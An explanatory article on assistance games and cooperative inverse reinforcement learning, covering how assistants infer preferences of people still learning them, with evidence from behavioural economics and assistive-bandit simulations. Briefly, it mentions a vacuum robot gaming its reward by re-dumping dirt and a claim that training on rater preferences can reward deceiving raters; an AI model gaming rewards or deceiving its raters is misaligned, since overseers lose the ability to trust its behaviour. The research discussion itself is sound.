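# Assistance games and value learning when people are still learning what they want

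## What is an assistance game, and what does it assume about the person?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that tries to serve a person's preferences without initially knowing what they are. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what makes that reward high or low, so the assistant has to work it out from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model under that name, which researchers shorten to CIRL. A similar 2014 model by Fern and colleagues, the hidden-goal model, treated the person as part of the environment, while the 2016 model made the person a second decision-maker who can choose to teach the assistant.

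Assistance games respond to an old worry about machines with fixed objectives. If a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again. An assistant in an assistance game is instead rewarded according to whatever the person's reward turns out to be, so it gains by finding out what that is. The approach also differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chat assistants, in which a model learns to produce responses that human raters prefer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that this method can reward deceiving the raters and gives a model little reason to ask a clarifying question.

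Most work on assistance games assumes that the person already knows what they want. But people often find out what they want by trying things, or decide only when asked, and what they want may change as they get older. Dropping the assumption changes the mathematics of the game, how an assistant should interpret behaviour, and sometimes what "helping" means.

### The game and one round of it

An assistance game has these parts:

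- a set of states s, the situations the world can be in;
- two sets of actions, one for the person (p) and one for the assistant (a);
- a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible values of the preference parameter θ, the numbers that fix what the person values;
- one reward function R(s, p, a; θ), which both players share;
- a starting distribution over states and values of θ, which both players know;
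- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Before the game begins, a starting state and a value of θ are drawn at random. The person sees θ, but the assistant does not. In each round, both players see the current state, act, receive the same reward and observe each other's action. The world then moves to its next state. In the 2016 version, the players act at the same time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) has the person move first, so that the assistant can respond within the round. In both versions, the players want the pair of strategies with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards.

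Because the assistant watches the person, each of the person's actions both produces some reward now and gives the assistant evidence about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how these two effects can conflict, using a small example about office supplies. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1, and the assistant initially considers every value of θ equally likely. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

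Suppose θ is 0.49, a faint preference for staples. A person who thought only of their own turn would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But an assistant that expects people to choose this way learns from two staples only that θ is below one half. Its average estimate is then 0.25, a strong preference for staples, so it makes 90 of them. This person values those at 45.9. If the person had made one of each, the assistant would have made 50 of each, worth 50. Giving up 0.02 on the first move therefore gains about 4 on the second. The person's best strategy is to make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

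The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, so neither player's objective has to mention teaching or learning. The gain from teaching can be large. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person steering across a grid while an assistant inferred which squares the person liked. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a doctoral dissertation that extends this work, reports the results. With three features to learn, the assistant afterwards lost an average of 11.3 in reward when the simulated person simply took the best route, and 0.2 when they chose an instructive one. With ten features, the losses were 16.1 and 4.3.

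But a person can teach this way only if they know their own preferences well. The person in the office-supplies game makes one of each because they know that θ is 0.49 and not 0.2. Someone who had never compared paperclips with staples could not make that calculation.

### Where the mathematics uses the person's knowledge

Planning for two players who hold different information is in general extremely hard, because each may have to track what the other believes, including what the other believes about them. The main theorem of the 2016 paper shows that assistance games are easier than this general case. Any assistance game can be converted into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which a single decision-maker acts over time while part of the situation stays hidden. Here the hidden part is θ, so the number of states in the POMDP is the number of world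 states multiplied by the number of possible values of θ.

The proof imagines a coordinator who sees only the information the two players share. Each round, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and the person a rule that specifies an action for each possible θ. The person then applies the rule to their own θ. The coordinator can reproduce any pair of strategies the two players might have followed. This works because the person's only private information is θ, which they receive once, before play begins. The players therefore lose nothing by basing their strategies on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ, plus, in the person's case, θ itself.

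Suppose instead that the person doesn't know θ and learns it by experiencing outcomes that only they can feel. Their private information then grows with every round, so the coordinator's rules would have to cover each history of private experience, and the hidden state would have to include the person's current beliefs. The theorem as it stands does not cover this case. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an assistant helping someone who is still learning their own preferences. For a given learning strategy, the assistant's problem can still be written as a POMDP, but its hidden state contains the person's internal state as well as the reward parameters.

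Assuming that the person knows θ also makes planning faster. The coordinator has an enormous list of options because it must consider every possible rule for how the person acts. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation shortens this list. A person who knows θ can work out exactly how well any of the assistant's plans would turn out for them, so the planner can keep only the person's best reply to each plan. In a toy cooking game with three possible recipes, this cut planning time from 394 seconds to about a tenth of a second. A person unsure of θ can only estimate a plan's value by averaging over their guesses about θ, so the shortcut no longer works in this form.

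Recent work has greatly extended assistance games but still assumes that the person knows the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, and it reduced the number of actions that real players needed. Their game has more than 10^400 possible goals, where earlier assistance games had fewer than 20, but the person can see the goal house. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac state explicitly that the human knows the objective. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let the preference differ from round to round, but the person observes the new one each time before acting. Their algorithms, one for each player, eventually earn on average at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm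 can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

### Reading preferences off behaviour

To learn θ from what the person does, the assistant needs a model of how θ affects behaviour. The standard one comes from inverse reinforcement learning. Whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the behaviour that gets the most reward, inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. In the Bayesian version, which Hadfield-Menell's dissertation uses, the assistant starts with a probability for each possible θ. After each choice it sees, it multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with that θ would have made that choice, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. That chance comes from the model of how people choose, so the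 result depends on the model.

The strictest model says that people always take the best action, in which case one slip would rule out the truth. Most researchers therefore use a softer one, the noisily optimal person:

P(action | state, θ) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under θ)

An action's value includes its immediate reward and the rewards likely to follow. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the action with the higher value. Suppose tea is worth one unit more to someone than coffee. At β = 0, they choose between the two at random. They choose tea about 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and about 95 per cent at β = 3, and the probability that they choose coffee approaches zero as β grows. Much of the formula's appeal is that it makes bad mistakes rarer than small ones.

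The value of β that the assistant assumes also affects how much it can learn. An assistant that assumes β = 0 treats behaviour as noise and learns nothing from it. Assuming a very high β also limits learning, because many values of θ then predict the same best route and the person cannot signal which is theirs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their simulated assistant lost the least reward at a value in between.

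The formula allows for mistakes but still assumes an informed person. The values inside the exponential are the true ones under θ, and β only controls how often the person errs. Over enough choices in the same situation, such a person will pick the best option most often. Chan and colleagues point out that this assumes the person knows what every option is worth and sometimes picks the wrong one by mistake. The formula cannot represent someone who picks the wrong option because they have not yet tried the right one.

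### A person who does not know yet

A diner has just moved to a street with two restaurants. One would suit the diner better in the long run, but the diner does not know which. The food at each varies from night to night, so the diner learns little from a single meal, and nothing about the other restaurant. An assistant books the tables and sees where the diner asks to go, but never learns how the food tasted.

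Mathematicians call the diner's problem a bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" gambling machine. A bandit is a repeated choice among options, or arms, whose payoffs the chooser can learn only by trying them. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, dates its study to a paper by Thompson in 1933. Each arm k pays out at random around some average μ_k that the chooser does not know. The usual score is regret, the reward lost by not having chosen the best arm every time. If μ* is the average of the best arm and T_k the number of times the chooser has tried arm k, then

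regret = sum over all arms of (μ* − μ_k) × T_k

Choosing an arm in order to find out about it, and not because it looks best now, is exploration. Exploration costs reward in the short run, and too little of it can cost far more later. Four simple choosers strike the balance differently:

- A greedy chooser takes the arm with the best average so far.
- An epsilon-greedy chooser does the same, except that with a small probability ε it picks an arm at random.
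- An upper-confidence chooser adds to each arm's average a bonus, larger for arms it has seldom tried, and takes the highest total.
- A Thompson-sampling chooser keeps a probability distribution over how good each arm might be, draws one value from each, and takes the arm with the highest draw.

The greedy rule does badly. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) explains that an unlucky first try can make the best arm look poor, and the greedy chooser then never tries it again. Its regret generally grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. A well-tuned epsilon-greedy rule reduces the growth to T^(2/3), according to *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024). With upper-confidence and Thompson sampling, regret grows roughly as the square root of T, which is close to the best that any method can guarantee across all problems. Some regret is unavoidable because a chooser who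 starts out not knowing which arm is best has to try worse ones to find out.

These rules are for machines, and experiments are needed to show how closely people follow them. But they give us a way to describe a learning person, someone who does not know θ and estimates it from experience. If the diner goes to the worse restaurant, the visit is a mistake under the noisily optimal model. In a bandit model, the diner may be experimenting, or may underrate the better restaurant after one bad evening there.

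### Discovering, constructing and changing a preference

The diner's preference, θ*, is fixed, but the diner has yet to learn it, so only their estimate of it changes. Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who tries several ways of arranging a desk to see what works. Learning a fixed preference in this way is preference discovery. Because θ* stays the same throughout, the assistance game still has a clear standard of success, and an assistant does well if the person ends up with more of what θ* rewards.

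Preference construction is different because the person forms the preference when asked. Suppose a kitchen fitter asks a customer whether the cupboard doors should be matt or gloss. The customer has never thought about it, looks at the two samples and says matt. The customer may already have preferred matt. Or they may have formed the preference on the spot, influenced by the showroom light and the order of the samples, and might have said gloss on another day. In that case, there was no θ for the assistant to estimate before the question came up.

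*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises this objection against assistance games in general. An assistant that is unsure which reward function a person has still assumes they have one. Drawing on Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values cannot be measured against one another, the paper argues that the "true" function may not exist. People have long disputed whether values clash as deeply as Berlin thought, but the cupboard doors example doesn't depend on his view. It only requires that for some choices the person has no ranking until someone asks. A probability distribution over possible values of θ cannot express that, however spread out it is.

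The third case is preference change, in which one definite preference replaces another. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. The parameter now needs a time index, θ_t, and the earlier and later Alice's preferences give conflicting standards of success. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the next θ depends on the current θ, the state of the world and the assistant's action, so the assistant can help cause the change. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead fix the whole sequence of preferences before play starts, so the assistant cannot affect it. They prove that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist well when preferences can respond to play.

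Whether a person has discovered their preferences or changed them depends partly on what the modeller includes in θ. In Carroll and colleagues' model, θ covers anything that affects how a person evaluates an outcome, including beliefs and moods as well as tastes, so the diner who learns which restaurant is better has a new θ. Under the bandit definition, the diner has the same θ* and a better estimate of it. If the diner switches restaurants, the assistant sees the same bookings under either definition.

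## How do people find out what they like?

Suppose the diner tries both restaurants for a month and ends up going to the same one every Friday. They may have discovered a preference they already had, or they may have constructed one, so that a different first week would have led to a different favourite. Every model of a learning person assumes one or the other, and also assumes something about how people go about trying things. Economists and psychologists have collected evidence on both questions.

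### Discovered or constructed

The economist Charles Plott set out the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). The hypothesis is that people have stable preferences but do not know them at first, and discover them through practice. That would explain why participants in economics experiments often make inconsistent choices, because they are still learning their preferences.

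Psychologists including Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and James Bettman argue that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever information is at hand. Part of the evidence is the preference reversal, in which someone picks option A over option B but then puts a higher price on B. According to *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay*, the other options on offer affect what people choose more than they affect the prices people name, because naming a price makes people think of what similar goods cost elsewhere. In AI research, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin's *Beyond expert users* (2026) models shoppers who form preferences while talking to an assistant.

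Whether people discover their preferences or construct them, they should become more consistent with practice, so consistency alone cannot show which account is right. If people discover their preferences, those with the same tastes should arrive at the same choices wherever they started, and the effect of the question's initial framing should wear off. If people construct them, an early answer can serve as a precedent for later ones, so two people who started differently may settle into different but steady habits.

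### How people explore when the payoffs are fixed

In most laboratory studies of exploration, the experimenter decides what each option is worth, so there is certainly something to discover. In *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (Wilson et al., 2014), people played a series of short games with two slot machines. The experimenters chose the machine for the first four plays of each game, so that the player saw either two payouts from each machine or one from the first and three from the second. The player then chose freely, once in some games and six times in others.

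The first free choice is informative because players have the same amount of information in both kinds of game at that point, and only the number of choices still to come differs. With six choices ahead, people picked the less familiar machine more often, which is called directed exploration. Their choices were also more variable, which is called random exploration.

Directed exploration resembles the upper-confidence rule, which adds a bonus for options the chooser has seldom tried. Random exploration is closer to Thompson sampling, which makes choices more random when the chooser is unsure. But the textbook versions of both rules use only past payouts, so they would treat the first free choice the same way in a long game as in a short one. People also consider how much use they will get out of what they learn.

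In the noisily optimal model, β measures how reliably a person chooses. With the same information, the same people choose more variably when more choices remain, as if their β were lower. An assistant that assumed a constant β would mistake this extra variability, which helps the person learn, for carelessness.

People sometimes choose an unfamiliar option for reasons other than exploration. When players lose points instead of winning them, they explore in the same two ways, but they also choose the less familiar machine more often, even when they have only one choice left and can't use what they learn. They seem more willing to gamble on the unknown when every option is bad.

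People also differ in how they respond to uncertainty. In the bandit task in *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making*, some participants consistently sought out uncertain options and others consistently avoided them, so the average effect across a group could be close to zero. Participants also tended to repeat their last choice, and to stay with an option after a win and switch after a loss. They relied on these habits more when they were more uncertain, which is when an upper-confidence chooser would explore most. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports that people usually approach uncertainty but avoid it when they are very unsure about all the options at once. A likely reason is that memory and time are limited, and learning about everything at once takes a lot of effort.

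No single rule from the bandit literature describes people well. The closest description combines an information bonus, some randomness, and a tendency to repeat choices. The bonus grows with the number of choices ahead and is negative for some people. Each person's mixture seems to be a trait of some kind. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* compares three common bandit tasks and finds that exploration can be measured in all of them but is unrelated to personality questionnaires. Asking people whether they are adventurous may therefore be a poor way to predict how they will explore.

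### Preferences that people never get round to learning

Slot-machine tasks reward people with points, and everyone prefers more points. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) describes an online experiment that was more like shopping, in which participants chose among fictitious goods over a limited number of rounds. The researchers assigned each participant a payoff rule, which stood in for their tastes, and gave them initial guesses about what the goods were worth to them. Participants eventually learned most, but not all, of their assigned tastes. They reversed earlier choices mainly in the first rounds, and tried fewer new goods over time.

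Their choices therefore became steadier before they had finished learning what they liked. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, explain why we should expect this. Trying something new means giving up something you already know you like, so it is often not worthwhile. People are less likely to learn whether they like something if they are impatient, poor or averse to risk, or if it is rare, expensive or must be bought in large quantities. In their model, people's choices eventually stabilise, but not necessarily on what they truly like best.

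The model also implies that people's undue pessimism about things they have not tried grows over time. If you overrate a good, you will probably try it and correct your mistake. If you underrate it, you may never try it and so never correct the mistake. A greedy bandit chooser has the same problem after one bad result. Even if the discovered preference hypothesis is entirely correct, the diner who goes to the same place every Friday might prefer the other restaurant and never find out.

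Because the researchers gave participants their preferences, the experiment can show how well people discover preferences that already exist. It doesn't show whether people choosing real goods have such preferences to discover.

### Habits in the supermarket

Purchase records from more than 280,000 supermarket shoppers, collected over several years, show that the longer shoppers had been buying the same product, the less likely they were to try a different one. They also responded better to coupons for alternatives when they had only recently settled on a product. The usual bandit models predict that people will become more likely to try something else, because when payoffs can change over time, a chooser who keeps taking the same option should grow less sure about the others. People do behave this way in laboratory tasks that pay in money or points.

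Buying a product may make people like it more, because they adjust their tastes to fit what they do. This would be preference construction through action. But shoppers chose when to start and stop buying, and people who like a product will buy it for longer and have less reason to switch. Long runs of purchases would therefore include more satisfied customers even if buying had no effect on taste. Both processes may be at work, and the purchase records alone cannot separate them. That would require varying the starting point at random.

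### Prices that start from a Social Security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including computer accessories, wine and chocolates, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student wrote down whether they would buy each item for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number, and then the most they would pay for it. Some answers led to real purchases, so the students had a reason to be honest.

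The digits affected how much the students offered, although they should not have. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. An arbitrary number that someone considers first, like these digits, is called an anchor. The students had little idea how much the items were worth to them, but more than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

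To rule out the possibility that the students simply didn't know enough about keyboards, Ariely and colleagues tested something people could fully experience before pricing it. They played a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones to 132 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some first considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, others considered 50 cents, and a third group considered no price. Over nine trials, everyone then stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. People who had first considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for 40. People asked for more money for longer sounds, but the gap between the groups did not close over the nine trials.

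An auction did not remove the effect of an arbitrary starting price either. Fifty-three students bid in groups of six to eight to be paid for listening to sounds. For the 60-second sound, the average bid was 67 cents in groups that had started from 10 cents and $2.11 in groups that had started from a dollar. Bids within each group moved closer together, but towards that group's own arbitrary level. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different sounds and considered a new price before each. On the third sound, students who had started at 90 cents and just considered 10 cents asked for 63 cents, while those who had started at 10 cents and just considered 90 cents asked for 45 cents. The first price mattered more than the latest one, as one would expect if people treat their first answer as a precedent.

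The same paper gives defenders of discovered preferences a good reply. In a version with 90 students and payments ten times as large, the anchor again affected prices, which averaged $3.55 among students with low numbers and $5.76 among those with high ones. But students then ranked the sound against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or finding that the milk was off, and the anchor made no difference to the ranking. They seem to have known how unpleasant the sound was, but not how to turn that into dollars, which few people ever practise.

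That reply does not cover every case. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, presents studies in which some people could not tell whether an experience was good or bad even after sampling it. That uncertainty would be hard to explain by unfamiliarity with prices.

Anchors also have a smaller effect than the early results suggested. When Maniadis and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 10-cent and 50-cent prices, they found a difference about half as large as the original and not statistically significant (p = 0.253). Data Colada, a blog about the reliability of behavioural research, pointed out that this result was too imprecise to settle much, because it was compatible with no effect and with one much larger than the original. When a large group of people considered selling a bottle of wine at an obviously random price, that price had no detectable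 influence on how much they later asked for it.

*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies. The average correlation between the anchor and the price people named was about 0.27. When the anchor was explicitly random, it was about 0.21, which accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in prices. The correlations in the Social Security experiment ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, which would account for between 10 and 27 per cent. Paying people for honest answers made no clear difference. Anchors related to the product had stronger effects, with a correlation of about 0.42, perhaps because people reasonably took them as information. Anchoring is probably real, but most of the variation in prices comes from other factors, and stable preferences could be a large part of them.

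### The same comics in a different order

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) changed only the order of people's experiences, whereas anchoring experiments change the question people are asked. Paid crowdworkers read 50 newspaper-style comics from five genres and rated each from 1 to 9. The analysis covers the 316 people who passed attention checks. One group of 40 saw the genres in rotation, and another group of 38 read the same comics ten at a time, one genre after another.

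The two groups rated some genres differently, which conflicts with the assumption in standard bandit models that each genre has a fixed average appeal. The rotating group rated liberal political cartoons 0.57 points higher, conservative ones 0.45 higher and family comics 0.29 higher. The differences for office comics and one-panel gags were too small to be reliable. People who read comics less than daily gave every genre higher ratings in the rotation, by as much as 1.5 points, while daily readers gave higher ratings in the blocks, by about 0.4 to 0.7 points. These subgroups had only 16 to 23 people each, so the sizes of the differences are rough, but their opposite directions are notable. Liu and colleagues suggest that light readers may be exploring their interests, or that the two kinds of reader tire of a genre at different speeds.

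Another 74 participants picked the genre of each comic themselves. They gave an average rating of 6.39, compared with 6.47 from people whose comics were chosen by an upper-confidence algorithm and 6.49 from people whose algorithm tried each genre in turn and then stuck with the best-rated one. These gaps are tiny, and Liu and colleagues treat this part of the study as exploratory. Still, 81 per cent of the people who chose for themselves felt the comics had captured their preferences well, compared with 75 and 77 per cent for the two algorithms. They were also the most likely to say afterwards that they would rather choose than receive recommendations. The method that gets the highest ratings along the way may not be the one people judge best at the end, so an assistant would have to decide which of the two counts as the person's preference.

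### What would tell the two accounts apart

The comics result counts against stable preferences only if a preference is a single number for each genre. Someone might have a stable liking for reading political cartoons a few at a time, and could discover it by reading too many in a row. Fewer results can count against the discovered preference hypothesis when a model lets preferences depend on more of a person's history.

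Lasting differences between people who started differently would be better evidence that preferences are constructed. But on Delaney and colleagues' theory, people with identical tastes can also settle on different goods, because the cost of trying things keeps some of them from ever trying the best one. The annoying-sound experiments avoid this problem, since everyone heard the sound, and their random starting points went on mattering. But they lasted only about 25 minutes and measured a price in money, which people seem least able to judge. The supermarket records covered years but had no random starting points. A fairer test would start people off at random with different real goods, such as foods or music, let them try all the alternatives free for months, and see whether their rankings converged.

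## Can a machine help someone who is still finding out what they like?

If one bad evening puts the diner off the better restaurant, the assistant could correct this by sometimes booking it anyway. But the assistant's only evidence about either place is where the diner asks to go next. Chan and colleagues modeled this situation as an assistive multi-armed bandit and worked out when the diner and assistant together can do better than the diner alone.

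### How the assistive bandit works

Every round has three steps:

1. The person requests an option, going by the options they have experienced so far and the rewards those brought.
2. The assistant sees the request and chooses an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person finds out which option the assistant chose and gets the reward from it. The assistant does not see the reward.

Each option's average reward never changes, so the person has a fixed preference to discover. The pair succeeds if its regret, measured in the person's rewards, is low. The assistant does not see the rewards and can learn about them only through the person's requests, unlike in the games that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, where it sees the reward after each round.

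The person follows a fixed learning rule, such as Thompson sampling, and the assistant plans around that rule. The assistant can always grant every request, so the best assistant never leaves the person worse off than they would be alone. But the pair cannot do better than the best possible bandit player, who sees every reward directly, so the assistant can help only people who play worse than that.

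### Helping someone who knows what they want

Suppose the diner knows which restaurant is better and asks for it most evenings, but now and then asks for the other by mistake. The assistant can simply book whichever restaurant the diner has requested more often so far. It goes wrong only on evenings when the worse restaurant leads or ties in the count of requests, and this becomes rapidly less likely as the requests add up. If the diner asks for the better restaurant with probability f* and the worse one with probability f, the chance of a wrong booking on evening t is at most

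exp(−t × (√f* − √f)²)

These chances add up to at most 1/(√f* − √f)² over infinitely many evenings. A diner who asks for the better restaurant 90 per cent of the time will get at most 2.5 wrong bookings on average. At 60 per cent, the limit is about 50. Multiplying these limits by the difference in quality between the restaurants gives a limit on regret.

A bandit player who starts without knowing the rewards cannot match this. On a fixed problem, even the best methods have regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, because the player can never be sure enough to stop checking the other options. The square-root growth described earlier is for the hardest problem of each length. Helping someone who knows their preferences is therefore easier than learning those preferences from scratch, even though the assistant never sees a reward.

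### Helping someone who is still learning

If the diner is still learning what they like, an assistant that always books the most requested restaurant can keep them at the worse one permanently. Chan and colleagues show that an assistant can avoid this by scheduling trials. Their result requires that, in every round, the person is most likely to request the option with the best average so far. Someone who usually requests that option but sometimes picks another by mistake meets this condition, even though they may explore far too little on their own.

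The assistant sets aside certain rounds for trying each option, whatever the person requests. These rounds never stop, but they become rarer. For example, it could reserve evenings 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and alternate between the two restaurants on them. That would use 10 of the first 1,000 evenings and 20 of the first million. On every other evening, it books whichever restaurant the diner has requested more often.

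The proof relies on the trials never stopping, so that the diner's meals at each restaurant increase without limit and the diner's average for each gets close to its true value. From some point on, the better restaurant has the better average, and the diner asks for it more often than the other. Requests for it eventually outnumber requests for the other, and the assistant then books it on every evening that is not a trial. Trials make up a shrinking share of evenings, so average regret per evening falls towards zero, which bandit researchers call consistency.

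The assistant makes sure that the diner tries everything, and the diner judges the meals. Counting the diner's requests reduces the effect of their mistakes. The guarantee applies only in the long run, however, so a diner with a few hundred evenings ahead might see little benefit. The guarantee also assumes that people judge a meal they did not ask for just as they would judge one they chose.

### A poor learner who is easy to help

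Some people who learn badly alone are very easy to assist. Suppose each option gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the person follows the win-stay, lose-shift rule. After a 1 they request the same option again, and after a 0 they request a different one at random. Alone, such a person never settles on one option. For example, if they choose between two restaurants, and the better one gives a good evening 80 per cent of the time and the worse one 40 per cent, they will spend a quarter of their evenings at the worse one in the long run.

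But the assistant knows which option it chose last, so the person's next request reveals the reward. If they ask for the same option, the last reward was 1, and if they ask for another, it was 0. The assistant can therefore reconstruct every reward one round late, give these rewards to the best available bandit strategy, and choose the option it recommends. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair then has the lowest regret any bandit player could achieve.

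The assistant in this argument uses the diner's requests only as reports on the previous meal and ignores where the diner wants to go. Chan and colleagues point out that a person could do equally well by always naming one fixed option after a good result and another after a bad one, though that would make no sense as a way of choosing restaurants. The argument also assumes that the person sticks to the rule. A diner who noticed that the assistant was overruling most of their requests might change how they make them or stop making them.

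### How much the requests must reveal

Chan and colleagues also work out the minimum number of bits of information that requests must reveal for assistance to succeed. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying the best of four options takes two bits if each is equally likely to be the best.

Suppose the assistant watches the requests, guesses which of the four options is best, and is wrong with probability f. To remove all remaining doubt, someone would have to tell it whether the guess was right, which takes at most one bit. If the guess was wrong, they would also have to say which of the other three options is best, which takes at most 1.58 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 3. That second message is needed only a fraction f of the time. The doubt left after watching the requests is therefore at most 1 + 1.58f bits, and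 the requests must have supplied the rest of the original two:

information in the requests ≥ 2 − 1 − 1.58f

For N options and an error rate of f, Chan and colleagues use a simpler, slightly looser version of the bound, (1 − f) × log₂N − 1. An assistant that is wrong 10 per cent of the time needs at least 0.8 bits with four options and about 8 bits with a thousand. The bound is too low when there are few options, because it subtracts a whole bit for whether the guess was right. At a 10 per cent error rate, that information amounts to only about half a bit, so with four options the assistant needs about 1.4 bits.

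People's requests can only reflect what they have experienced. A diner who has been to only one of two restaurants can't tell the assistant whether they like the other, however clearly they communicate. An assistant that always chooses the option that seems best so far will therefore do worse than one that also has the person try the options enough times to learn what they like.

### Five simulated learners

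To test the theory, Chan and colleagues simulated games of 50 rounds with four options. Each option paid 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise nothing, and they drew these probabilities at random for every game. Five kinds of learner played the part of the person:

- an epsilon-greedy learner, who chose at random a tenth of the time;
- a win-stay, lose-shift learner;
- a Thompson-sampling learner;
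- an upper-credible-limit learner, who follows a noisy relative of the upper-confidence rule that researchers have used to model human choices;
- a Gittins-index learner, who follows the best possible strategy for an endless bandit in which later rewards count for less.

The assistant was a neural network with a memory of past requests and its own choices. Chan and colleagues trained one for each kind of learner over about half a million simulated games, adjusting it towards choices that earned the learner more reward. The training procedure used the rewards, but the assistant never received them as input.

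Assistance reduced regret for every learner except the Gittins-index learner, who was already close to the best possible. The win-stay, lose-shift learner gained the most, reaching an average regret of 3.5 with help, but the Gittins-index learner, the best without help, had 3.2. In theory the assisted learner should have done at least as well, and Chan and colleagues attribute the gap to imperfect training. Imperfect training would also explain why the Gittins-index learner did slightly worse with help than without, since an ideal assistant could have matched the unassisted result by granting every request.

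Assistance tended to work better for learners whose early requests revealed more about the best option. For about a dozen learners, including less random variants of the epsilon-greedy and Thompson-sampling ones, Chan and colleagues measured how many bits the first five rounds of requests revealed about that option. The correlation between this figure and assisted regret was −0.82. Less random learners were generally easier to help. Many of the dozen were variants of the same two rules, so there were fewer independent cases than learners, but the direction of the correlation fits the theory.

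### When the assistant assumes the wrong learner

All these assistants knew what kind of learner they were helping. Chan and colleagues then paired each one with every other kind of learner, and also trained an assistant for a noisily optimal person. The table shows the change in total reward over 50 rounds compared with no assistance. Each row is a kind of person, and each column is what the assistant assumed about them.

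| The person is | Epsilon-greedy | Win-stay, lose-shift | Thompson sampling | Upper credible limit | Gittins index | Noisily optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +0.94 | +3.75 | +0.80 | +0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.33 | +0.66 | +0.60 | +0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +1.76 | −1.19 | +2.51 | +2.43 | +0.74 | +1.28 |
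| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Noisily optimal | +0.24 | +1.17 | +1.24 | +1.28 | −3.09 | +1.46 |

An assistant that assumed the learner already knew what they wanted reduced the learner's reward in every case but one. The epsilon-greedy learner lost almost 4 points this way, the worst result in the table. It gained reward only when the assistant had the right model of how it learns, and lost reward under the other five models. A wrong guess about how someone learns can therefore be worse than no assistant.

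The assistant trained for an epsilon-greedy person was the safest. It helped all four learners who had room to improve, and even the person who already knew what they liked. One likely reason is that most sensible learners, like the epsilon-greedy one, usually ask for whatever has done best so far. The assistant trained for the Gittins-index learner was the most harmful, lowering reward for everyone except the upper-credible-limit learner.

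Chan and colleagues also measured how well the assistant could estimate the payoffs from five requests, before it acted on its estimate. For all five learners, the estimate was worse when the assistant assumed the person was noisily optimal than when it used the correct model. For three of them, that assumption led the assistant to give the true payoffs less weight than it had before seeing any requests, so it would have been better off ignoring the requests.

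### Taking turns, or letting the assistant go first

An assistant that overrides requests suits some tasks better than others, so Chan and colleagues tried two other arrangements. In the first, the person and the assistant take turns choosing. This is harder because the assistant has to make some early choices knowing almost nothing, and the person still makes some late choices, which may be mistaken, after the assistant has found the best option. In the second, the assistant goes first each round and either chooses an option itself or lets the person choose. It sees what the person would choose only if it gives up its own turn.

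Assistance still reduced regret for the epsilon-greedy, upper-credible-limit, and win-stay, lose-shift learners in both arrangements, but win-stay, lose-shift lost much of its advantage. When the assistant can override a request, the person can use the request purely to communicate, and an unwise one does no harm. In these arrangements the person gets whatever they pick, so someone who abandons a good restaurant after one bad meal actually has to eat somewhere else.

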